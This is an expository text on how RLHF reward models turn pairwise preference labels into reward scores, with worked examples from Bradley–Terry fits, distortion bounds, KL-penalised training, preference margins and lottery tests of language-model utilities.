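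Comparisons matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as part of a longer process in which developers first train the model on example answers, then use comparisons to shape style and other qualities that are hard to specify. For mathematics and similar tasks, they reward answers that a program can check. He reports that most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry models.

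Academic studies find that preference data from AI annotators perform about as well as human data, but Lambert says leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some developers ask a language model to judge responses directly instead of fitting scores, though these judges tend to do worse on tests of reward models. Annotators often rate how much better the preferred response is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers most commonly keep only the record of which response won.

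### What the training converges to

Much of the statistical work on Bradley–Terry models assumes that true scores exist and asks how quickly training finds them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record contains prompt x, with y as the chosen response and y′ as the rejected one. The conditional preference distribution is the probability that y wins, given that the record compares y with y′:

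ω(y over y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

This is the preference information in the data, whatever process produced them. A Bradley–Terry model can represent it exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair in the data,

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The left-hand side is the odds that y beats y′, so the odds must multiply along a chain, as the product rule requires.

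One way to guarantee this is to draw the chosen and rejected responses independently of each other, given the prompt. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses that appear in the data as follows.

| Response | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses | Ratio | Score (log of the ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.10 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | −1.61 |

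With independent draws, the probability of a record in which A beats B is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the probability of one in which B beats A is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The odds are 3 to 1, which a gap of 1.10 predicts. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this holds in general, and that the score is

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)),

where p₊ is the distribution of chosen responses and p₋ the distribution of rejected ones. They also prove a converse. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the preference probabilities, some process with independent draws would produce the same probabilities, even if the actual process was different.

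The score therefore measures how much more typical a response is of the chosen responses than of the rejected ones, which may have nothing to do with how much anyone likes it. Some developers create comparisons without annotators by taking the chosen response from a strong language model and the rejected one from a weak model. Suppose the strong model is 100 times as likely as the weak one to write a certain answer with a stock opening phrase, and both are equally likely to write the answer without it. The phrase then adds ln 100, or about 4.61, to the score, though nobody has said they like it.

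Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong when a developer makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then far from independent. In the extreme case, the edited version always wins, so the odds are infinite and no finite scores can represent them.

When the data do not fit the Bradley–Terry form, training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that the average loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the predicted preference probabilities approximate the actual ones. Training therefore finds the closest approximation that the Bradley–Terry form allows, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

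Savage's boy chooses the pony over the ordinary bicycle 55 per cent of the time, the sophisticated bicycle over the pony 55 per cent of the time, and the sophisticated bicycle over the ordinary one 99 per cent of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit places the pony 0.84 above the ordinary bicycle and the sophisticated bicycle 0.84 above the pony. The model then predicts 70 per cent instead of 55 for each comparison with the pony, and 84 per cent instead of 99 for the two bicycles. If the two bicycles appear ten times as often as each of the other pairs, both gaps grow to 1.61, even though his preferences and choice frequencies have not changed. The model then predicts that he will choose the pony over the ordinary bicycle 83 per cent of the time.

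More data of the same kind would not correct this. In an experiment with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of preference probabilities so that they no longer fitted the Bradley–Terry form but still had the same closest approximation in that form, and trained networks on up to 131,072 comparisons from each version. The fitted scores approached the same target in both cases, so a developer who checked only whether the scores converged would not have noticed the difference. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the original version and 6.6 points in the altered one.

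### One label per pair

The loss in the first table keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches zero. If the network can give each response any score, the best gap for a pair with one label is infinite, and it remains infinite if a second annotator agrees with the first. If k of n annotators choose one response, the best gap is ln(k/(n − k)), which is finite only if the annotators disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a best fit exists if every response is chosen over every other at least once, which cannot happen when each pair has a single label.

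Rankings don't solve the problem either. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. But comparisons taken from a single ranking are always consistent, so the top response wins all of its comparisons, and the score that fits them best is again infinitely far above the rest.

In practice something other than the label, such as regularisation (a penalty on large scores), determines how wide the gap becomes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, which guarantees a single finite solution. For two responses and one label, the best gap is 2.1 if λ is 0.1, 3.9 if λ is 0.01, and 5.8 if λ is 0.001. The gap changes with the developer's choice of λ even though the annotator's preference stays the same.

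The length of training has a similar effect. If training changes only this gap, and each step is a fixed multiple of the slope of the loss, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time. Once the gap is wide, training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it.

A real network can't set each response's score independently, because the same weights produce all the scores. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one response has a source for its main claim and the other has none, and annotators choose the response with the source in 80 of them. If the network can't distinguish those 80 pairs from the other 20, it fits the labels best by scoring the sourced response higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, in all 100. This gives something like a choice frequency even though each pair has only one label, but the frequency describes a class of pairs, and the network determines which pairs are in that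 class.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that ordinary RLHF can learn how strong preferences are only through such generalisation between comparisons. It plausibly does learn something about strength this way. If annotators choose less consistently when an improvement is small, the kinds of improvement that matter little to them will get smaller reward gaps. Comparisons with a third response also help. Someone who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B probably prefers B to C, so a network that learns these strengths correctly will also predict more of the choices correctly.

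But wide gaps are poor evidence that the network has learned this. Pukdee and colleagues trained four versions of a reward model's final layer, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them all on responses from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the test labels.

| Training data | Reported gap | Test pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
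| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 82.2% |

A gap of 10.8, read as log odds, means odds of more than 40,000 to 1, yet the version with that gap misordered about a quarter of the test pairs. The first two datasets emphasise safety, so some of those errors probably come from the change of subject between training and testing. But the version trained on UltraFeedback had the widest gaps and got 18 per cent of the pairs wrong. The SHP version had the narrowest gaps and was more accurate than two of the others.

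### A spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice

Pooling also can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one if both win almost every time. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators would nearly always reject the worse response in both pairs. If they do so 99 per cent of the time, both fitted reward gaps are 4.60, though avoiding the dangerous advice matters far more than avoiding the spelling error.

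The gaps could even be in the wrong order. Anyone can see an obvious spelling error, but it may take medical knowledge to recognise dangerous advice. If annotators notice the dangerous advice only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise choose it, the gap for advice is 2.20, less than half the gap for spelling.

Davidson and Marschak's theory did not cover choices that always go the same way, so they would have excluded both pairs. Developers have no such filter, and they cannot tell from a single label whether a pair should be excluded.

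Direct comparisons between the two faults can restore their order. Suppose annotators also compare sound advice that contains a spelling mistake with dangerous advice in perfect spelling. Equal gaps would predict an even split. If annotators choose the sound advice 99 times in 100, and all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit puts the misspelt response 3.9 below the faultless one and the dangerous response 7.8 below it, so the more serious fault now has the larger gap. But the factor of two comes only from fitting one scale to three near-certain choices. It would be the same if the advice were slightly misleading instead of dangerous, as long as annotators still preferred the misspelt response 99 times in 100.

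Such comparisons are possible only between responses to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum are more concerned with choices between prompts. In their example, one language model corrects a serious medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. A second model does better on two other prompts, but each improvement is worth only 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far more valuable overall. No label compares the medical improvement with the other two.

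Whitfill and Slocum prove that any algorithm using only such labels will fail to select the developer's most preferred model for some combination of preferences and available models. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often algorithms fail. The theorem also assumes that labels record only which response is better, without any error, so it doesn't address whether strength of preference can be inferred from choice frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum argue against that inference separately, using the example of spelling and medical advice and the lack of repeated labels.

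### Annotators who disagree

So far the annotators could all have had the same preferences. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of them mildly prefer response A to response B, with a strength of 1, and 40 per cent strongly prefer B, with a strength of 5. If each of them always chooses the response they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of A. The mean strength is

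0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4,

which favours B, the same reversal as with tea and coffee.

Some randomness in people's choices would help here. Suppose each annotator follows their own Bradley–Terry model with a noise of 1. Those who mildly prefer A choose it only 73 per cent of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost always choose B. A then wins 44 per cent of the comparisons, and the fitted gap favours B by 0.24, which is the right direction but much smaller than the average difference of 1.4. If the noise is halved, A wins 53 per cent and the gap favours A again. Less noise in annotators' choices can therefore make the pooled scores a worse guide to average strength.

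Calculating the mean as −1.4 assumes that a strength of 5 for one person is five times a strength of 1 for another. People's own preferences don't establish this, because multiplying anyone's value function by a positive number doesn't change what it represents. If we divide the minority's strengths by five, the mean becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and A is better on average. B is better on average only if the minority's preference is more than 1.5 times as strong as the majority's on a common scale. We could construct such a scale by counting just-noticeable differences, as Argenziano and Gilboa do, or by giving everyone's best and worst outcomes the same values. Either method involves an ethical choice about how much each person's preferences count, which can't be derived from the labels. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the issue by treating only the developer's preferences as relevant.

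Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement as one case of hidden context, their term for anything that affects the labels but is not in the network's input. Another case is the criterion each annotator used in datasets such as HH-RLHF, where some judged how helpful the responses were and others how harmless. In one of their examples, a chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to see how they could afford college.

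Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that in such cases pooled training yields scores that rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a small penalty on large scores, and a model free to give any response any score. Fitting scores to numerical ratings by least squares would instead give each response its average utility.

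Because the Borda count covers all the responses, adding a third response can reverse the gap between two others. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators still prefer A to B and 40 per cent prefer B to A, but there is now a response C. If the majority ranks the three A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A, then A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time and so averages 60 per cent. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, so it averages 70 per cent and gets the higher score. If the majority instead ranks them A, C, B and the minority B, A, C, then A averages 80 per cent and B 40 per cent. Everyone's preference between A and B is the same in both cases. As with the boy's bicycles, the gap between two responses depends on which other responses the developer included in the comparisons. This dependence also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, which Siththaranjan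 and colleagues regard as a weakness in RLHF.

### How much average utility pooling can cost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion, which is the average utility of the best available policy divided by the average utility of the policy a method produces, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility. They assume that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same parameter β, so that the user chooses y over y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))). A large β means users reliably choose what they prefer. The shared range and β provide the common scale needed to compare utilities between people.

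If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited data. For large β this is about β/2. With two or more comparisons per user, the same limit applies to every method that gives little weight to a response which loses to all the others.

The proof uses a small group with intense preferences. Suppose that β = 5 and that 2.5 per cent of users give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining users give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. The small group chooses the special response almost every time, while the remaining users choose against it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every response beats every other half the time. No amount of pairwise comparison data can therefore identify the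 special response, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

Reward models can do worse than this limit. Without a restriction on how far training may move the policy, RLHF chooses the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion in this case is at most the square of the limit and, for large β, at least about β.

| β | How often a user picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
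|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers also keep the policy close to a reference policy. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially in β, and if the developer does not draw the two responses in a pair independently, no function of β bounds it. The cause is the same one that distorted the boy's gaps. When one response appears in most of the comparisons, the fit loses accuracy on rare pairs. If the reference policy rarely produces that common response, training has to select among the responses whose scores are least accurate.

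An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no scores and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit in the third column, with or without the restriction. The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. For large β, a lower-ranked model could be about β times as useful on average as the top one.

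These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in actual populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and held out other ratings to measure utility directly. For the group that fared worst, Nash learning had a mean distortion of 1.28, so that group got about 78 per cent of the utility that the best single policy for it would have provided. A method that used each person's group memberships reduced the figure to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite response that the policy is free to give. Pooling loses the most utility when a few people care a great deal about something that most people barely care about, and the labels alone do not show whether this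 is true of the annotators.

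## What scale of reward the training of a language model needs

The harm from a wrong reward gap depends on how the developer uses the scores. Some uses need only the order of the responses, so every gap could be the wrong size without changing the result, as long as the order stayed the same.

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, and software returns the one with the highest score. Suppose n is 2 and the model has three possible responses, each with probability 1/3. The software returns the worst response only if both draws produce it, which has probability 1/9. It returns the best if either draw produces it, which has probability 5/9, and the middle one with the remaining probability of 3/9. These probabilities are the same whether the scores are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 5.

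Training would also need only the order of the responses if a developer could make the model give any response she liked to any prompt. She would have it always give the response with the highest score. In practice, she needs a scale because she wants the model to stay close to its starting point and because a change that improves one answer can make another worse.

### The optimum under a penalty

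In RLHF, the policy gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y | x), so for each prompt it is a lottery over responses. Its expected reward is the probability-weighted average of the responses' scores. Maximising expected reward therefore treats the scores as vNM utilities, and it leads to the policy the developer wants only if average scores rank lotteries over responses as she does.

Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, where β now stands for the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, training aims to maximise

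Σ π(y | x)·r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y | x)·ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

The best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. To check this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β·ln Z(x) − β · Σ π(y | x)·ln(π(y | x) / π*(y | x)).

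The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal.

The table applies the formula to three equally likely responses with β = 1.

| | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Best of two draws, with either set of scores | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
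| Penalised training, rewards 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Penalised training, rewards 0, 1, 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.6% |

Both sets of rewards put the responses in the same order, but they produce different policies. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each response is 2.7 times as likely as the one below it. With rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the best response is about 55 times as likely as the middle one. Changing β cannot turn one policy into the other, because equal gaps in reward give equal ratios of probability whatever β is. But it can correct a wrong overall unit, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

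If the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of the gap between two rewards is the odds that annotators choose one response over the other. So if two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model gives them in the same proportion as annotators choose them. If annotators choose one of them three times as often as the other and β is 0.1, the model gives it 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as often. How strongly the model favours a response therefore depends on both β and how consistently annotators chose it.

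If we ignore the penalty, the gaps between rewards also determine whether a certain outcome is better than a gamble. Suppose a model can respond to a medical question with a dangerous answer, a referral to a doctor or a complete correct answer. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, always giving the referral is as good as an even chance of the other two. It is worse if the rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and better if they are 0, 1 and 1.2. An annotator who ranks the responses gives the same labels in all three cases.

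### Trading one prompt against another

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about such labels needs only two prompts. One might ask for the dose of a drug and the other for a wedding toast. Training can produce either of two models that differ only on these prompts. Model A gives the better answer about the dose, and model B writes the better toast.

A developer who builds software for clinics might value the better dose at 10 and the better toast at 1, and so prefer model A. A developer who builds a greeting-card app might reverse those values and prefer model B. But they agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they would give the same labels, however many comparisons they made. An algorithm that receives the same labels must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it covers RLHF and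 every other method that uses only such labels.

To find out what information would be enough, Whitfill and Slocum apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to preferences over whole models. They use a version of the theory in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. Prompts take the place of states, since the answer "yes" may be good on one prompt and terrible on another. The axioms hold if and only if some reward function r ranks the models by

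Σ π(y | x)·r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all prompts and responses. There is no separate weight for how often users send each prompt, so r has to reflect that as well as what is at stake.

Their second result concerns uniqueness. Another function r′ represents the same preferences over models exactly when

r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x),

with a single positive number a for all prompts and any constant b(x) for each prompt. The constants are harmless because every model has to give some response to prompt x, so each model's total changes by the same b(x). The factor a must be the same everywhere. For the clinic developer, model A is ahead by 10 − 1 = 9. If we multiply only the rewards for toasts by 20, it falls behind by 10.

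For training, the developer needs to know how a gap between reward scores on one prompt compares with a gap on another. Pairwise labels do not allow her to compare the scores themselves across prompts, but she does not need to. Comparisons within each prompt do not show how gaps compare across prompts, even if they measure strength of preference perfectly within the prompt. Money would provide a common unit, which is why Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators what they would pay for an improvement.

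### When the noise differs between prompts

The Bradley–Terry model puts all prompts on one scale, because the same logistic curve converts every reward gap into a choice frequency. But a fitted gap is at best the strength of a preference divided by the noise in people's choices. If the noise differs between prompts, each prompt's gaps have their own multiplier, which the uniqueness result rules out.

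Suppose an improvement in the dose is worth 4 to the developer and an improvement in the toast is worth 1. To isolate the effect of noise, suppose the annotators share these values exactly but find doses hard to judge and toasts easy. The two responses to each prompt start out equally likely, and β is 1.

| | Drug dose | Wedding toast |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the improvement | 4 | 1 |
| Noise in annotators' choices | 4 | 0.5 |
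| How often annotators choose the better response | 73% | 88% |
| Fitted reward gap | 1 | 2 |
| How often the trained model gives the better response | 73% | 88% |
| The same, if training used the true worth | 98% | 73% |

Training on the fitted gaps gives more weight to the toast prompt, although the dose prompt matters four times as much. Adjusting β would not help, because it multiplies both gaps by the same number. This kind of error is probably common, because noise should be greatest on prompts whose answers take expertise to judge, and some of those prompts, such as medical and legal ones, also have the highest stakes.

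Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs between prompts in a training run. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to the labels without a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 comparisons from a validation set. The average loss fell, but for 27 per cent of the prompts the loss was higher at the end than at the start. Some of these increases may be ordinary failures to generalise that more data would have prevented. But to the extent that the model had to get worse on some prompts, the labels contained no information about where this would matter least to the developer.

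They also ran an experiment in which the correct scale was known. Another reward model served as the true utility function and scored pairs of responses from a public dataset. They trained one copy of a language model with 7 billion parameters on which response scored higher, and a second copy on the size of the gap. The second copy's responses had a true reward 50 per cent higher on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the first copy did after more than 14,000. The two copies did about equally well on pairs with small gaps, so the advantage came from pairs with larger gaps. A correct scale can therefore improve training considerably, but the researchers had the scale from the start, whereas in practice annotators would have to supply it.

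### Does a decision under risk require strength of preference?

The reward used in training must reflect which risks the developer would accept on one response for the sake of another. People often call this strength of preference. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, hold that making the best decisions when outcomes are uncertain requires knowing the strength of preferences. They imagine an AI system that can take either a risky action, which is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, or a safe one with mediocre results. If people only slightly prefer the good result to the mediocre one, the safe action may be better, but a strong preference could justify the risk.

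Suppose Anna and Ben are now developers, and both value a catastrophe at 0, a mediocre result at 0.8 and a good result at 1. The safe action always gives the mediocre result, while the risky one gives the good result 90 per cent of the time and a catastrophe otherwise. Anna's vNM utility equals her value function, so for her the risky action has an expected utility of 0.9 and the safe one 0.8, and she wants the system to take the risk. On Ben's curve, the mediocre result has a utility of 0.91, which is higher than the risky action's expected utility of 0.90, so he wants the safe action. They need different reward functions even though their preferences are equally strong.

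Conversely, in the example with the three job offers, Anna and Ben valued the middle job differently but ranked every lottery the same way, so one reward function would have served both. Strength of preference is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for decisions under risk, unless a further condition ties it to vNM utility.

Kaufmann and colleagues could reply that they define strength as the utility difference, which makes the claim true if the utility is vNM utility. But they estimate strength from signals such as how quickly annotators answer and how often annotators agree. These signals may indicate either an easy choice or a strong preference. Using them to infer which risks a developer would accept requires a further argument.

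Strength has a better defence when a system acts many times. Suppose the system faces the same choice in a million separate conversations, and the total value is the sum of the values in each. The risky action then produces a total of about 900,000, give or take a few hundred, against 800,000 for the safe one. If Ben's caution applies to the total, he should now agree with Anna, because the total carries hardly any risk. The defence does not hold if the failures are not independent. If a single flaw in the model would cause a catastrophe in every conversation or in none, the developer faces the original gamble with a million times as much at stake. The defence also does not hold if Ben cares about the risk to each user as well as the total.

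A developer who knows the strength of her preferences knows much more than their order, and may often use that strength to approximate the reward scale that training needs. Pairwise labels don't directly measure strength of preference or attitude to risk, because an annotator who compares two finished responses does not compare one improvement with another or face a gamble.

### Reshaping the scores

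Some developers combine scores from several reward models, and simply adding them up has implications for risk. Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while another scores 2 and 1. Both add up to 3, although the first may be dangerous. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, bend the individual scores before adding them. Their curve comes from a family of utility functions that economists use for risk-averse consumers:

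- T(r) = ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) if r is above a threshold τ;
- T(r) = k·(r − τ) if r is at or below it.

The threshold marks an acceptable score. A larger γ makes further gains above it count for less, and a larger k makes shortfalls count for more. If γ is 1, the first line becomes ln(r − τ + 1). Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried several settings and kept the one with the highest average win rate on validation data, which was τ = 0, γ = 1 and k = 2, applied only to harmlessness. This setting gives the first response 5 − 4 = 1 and the second 2 + ln 2 = 2.69.

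They trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, with this transformation and used a larger Gemma model to judge it against a version trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the transformed version won 75 per cent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness. The extra penalty below the threshold mattered most. Without it, helpfulness fell sharply because the model often avoided answering. The gains on both criteria are useful, but the researchers chose the curve by its win rates and did not measure anyone's attitude to risk.

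Transforming the scores nonlinearly also makes the free constant for each prompt matter. Adding 3 to the harmlessness scores of all responses to the prompt above would not change how well they fit the annotators' comparisons, and with a plain sum it would lead to the same policy. But the transformed totals would become 5 + ln 2 = 5.69 and 2 + ln 5 = 3.61, so the possibly dangerous response would get the higher total. In practice the fitting procedure sets the constant, but not according to how harmful the responses are. To use such a threshold safely, a developer needs separate evidence about which scores are acceptable on each prompt.

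An earlier proposal, by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in 2024, changed how training turns choice frequencies into rewards. They described a family of objectives in which the reward is an increasing function of the probability that one response beats another. If that function is the log odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the result is ordinary RLHF. They suggested using the probability itself, an identity link in statistical terms. A response's reward is then its average probability of winning, as in the Borda count.

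Their reason was that the logarithm makes the penalty useless when annotators always agree. Suppose there are two responses, equally likely at the start, and annotators always choose the first. The log odds are infinite, so the best policy never gives the second response, however large β is. With the identity link, the first response always beats the second and ties with itself, for an average of 75 per cent, while the second averages 25 per cent, a gap of 0.5. The trained model then gives the first response 62 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time if β is 0.1, so the penalty works again. But the gap is 0.5 for any two responses that annotators always rank the same way, whether they differ by a spelling mistake or by dangerous medical advice, so it doesn't measure how much is at stake.

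### Preference margins

Other methods do not assign a score to each response. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, assign each pair of outcomes a number M(z, z′), called a preference margin. The only requirement is that M(z, z′) = −M(z′, z). They interpret the margin as the amount of utility one would trade to get z rather than z′. Subtracting one half from the probability that people choose z over z′ gives one such margin.

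Ordinary rewards are the special case in which margins add up along a chain, so that M(z, z″) = M(z, z′) + M(z′, z″). The choices of Savage's boy do not fit that case. If we compute margins from his choice frequencies, each comparison with the pony has a margin of 0.05, but the margin between the two bicycles is 0.49, not the 0.10 that adding them would give. Margins can represent his choices exactly, and they can also represent cycles. Colaço Carr and colleagues mention a robot whose user prefers whichever behaviour is better on two out of three features, which can produce a cycle.

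Since there is no score to maximise, the goal is to find a policy whose average margin against every other policy is at least zero. Under standard conditions on how the system moves between situations, such a policy provably always exists, even for tasks of unlimited length, and its choices need depend only on the current situation. Finding it exactly takes a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, as with ordinary rewards.

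If the developer can choose any policy and one response beats or ties with every other, always giving that response is a solution, whatever the sizes of the margins. The sizes matter when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.1, and C beats A by 0.3. The solution gives A and C 20 per cent of the time each and B 60 per cent of the time. If all three margins were equal, it would give each response a third of the time.

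Margins do not require strengths to fit on a single scale, but they still need a scale, because the method averages them as expected utility averages utilities. Treating margins derived from choice frequencies as amounts of utility that someone would trade is a further assumption, and it fails for the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice. The general framework also uses margins between outcomes in different situations. For a chatbot, that could mean comparing an answer about a drug dose with a wedding toast, which annotators do not usually do.

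### A lottery test on language models

One can also test whether utilities fitted to choice frequencies work as vNM utilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran this test on language models in *Utility Engineering*, which is relevant to developers who use AI annotators. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility and its own variance.

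A fitted scale of this kind predicted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's choices, against 50 per cent for answers generated at random. GPT-4o is a large OpenAI model from 2024. For the lottery test, the researchers then added gambles to the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble from the models' choices and compared it with the average utility of its outcomes. Davidson and Marschak's theory implies a similar test.

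The two figures were closer together in more capable models. The correlation between the average error and a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was about −0.9. The researchers also used implicit lotteries, which state no probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with the average utility of victories by individual candidates. In the revised version of the paper, the correlation for implicit lotteries was −0.68. This test is harder to interpret because it depends on the model's own probabilities, the difficulty Ramsey's method was meant to solve.

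Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly resemble expected utility maximisers. The correlations support a trend in that direction, but they do not show that the remaining errors are small. A simpler explanation for the trend could be that larger models answer more consistently. When a weak model answers partly at random, the utilities estimated for both gambles and outcomes are unreliable. More consistent answers would therefore reduce the error even if the model's attitude to risk stayed the same.

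Averaging the absolute errors also hides their direction. If Ben's choice frequencies followed his values, the even chance of job a or job c would get a utility of 0.3, like job b, while the average for its outcomes would be 0.5. If all his gambles came out 0.2 too low, that would be evidence that the frequencies measure something other than his vNM utility, but if half came out 0.2 too high and half 0.2 too low, the errors might only be noise. The mean absolute error would be the same in both cases, so it would be more informative to report whether gambles came out above or below the average of their outcomes.

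The format of the questions is another reason for caution. The model must answer "A" or "B", with no option for indifference. The researchers ask each question with the options in both orders, so they count a model that always picks the first option as indifferent. The utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated or reworded the questions or relabelled the options, so they are probably not just an effect of one prompt. But nothing was at stake in the choices, and a capable model may have learned from textbooks how one is supposed to evaluate a gamble.

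Using the same utilities, the paper also reports that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. In principle, such an exchange rate depends only on how the model ranks outcomes, because it matches two quantities that the model ranks as equally good. But the researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities of different quantities, so the exact figure also depends on the curve.

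Another finding does rely on utility differences as measures of strength. Mazeika and colleagues used the difference in utility between two outcomes to measure the severity of a future reversal of the model's preference between them. Larger models assigned lower utility to more severe reversals, which the researchers describe as less willingness to change deeply held preferences. Even a perfect result in the lottery test would show only that the differences are differences in vNM utility. Showing how deeply a model holds a preference, if that means anything for a language model, would require a different kind of evidence.

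## Collecting direct evidence of how strong a preference is

A developer who needs to know how strong a preference is, beyond how the responses rank, can ask annotators for more information. The table lists five ways to get evidence of strength, the main assumption behind each, and a sign that the assumption has failed.

| What annotators do | Main assumption | Extra cost | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
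| Choose which of two improvements to have | Neither improvement affects the value of the other | Many more questions | The choices don't add up |
| Name the most they would pay for an improvement | They are neutral to risk in money | Slightly more time per pair | The amounts don't predict choices between whole models |
| Compare responses while software times them | Quicker answers mean stronger preferences | Almost none | The times are unrelated to agreement |
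| Compare a pair that others also compare | More agreement means a stronger preference | Several labels per pair | Everyone agrees even on trivial improvements |
| Say in words how much better a response is | "Slightly" means the same to everyone | Very little | Annotators use the grades at very different rates |

### Choosing between two swaps

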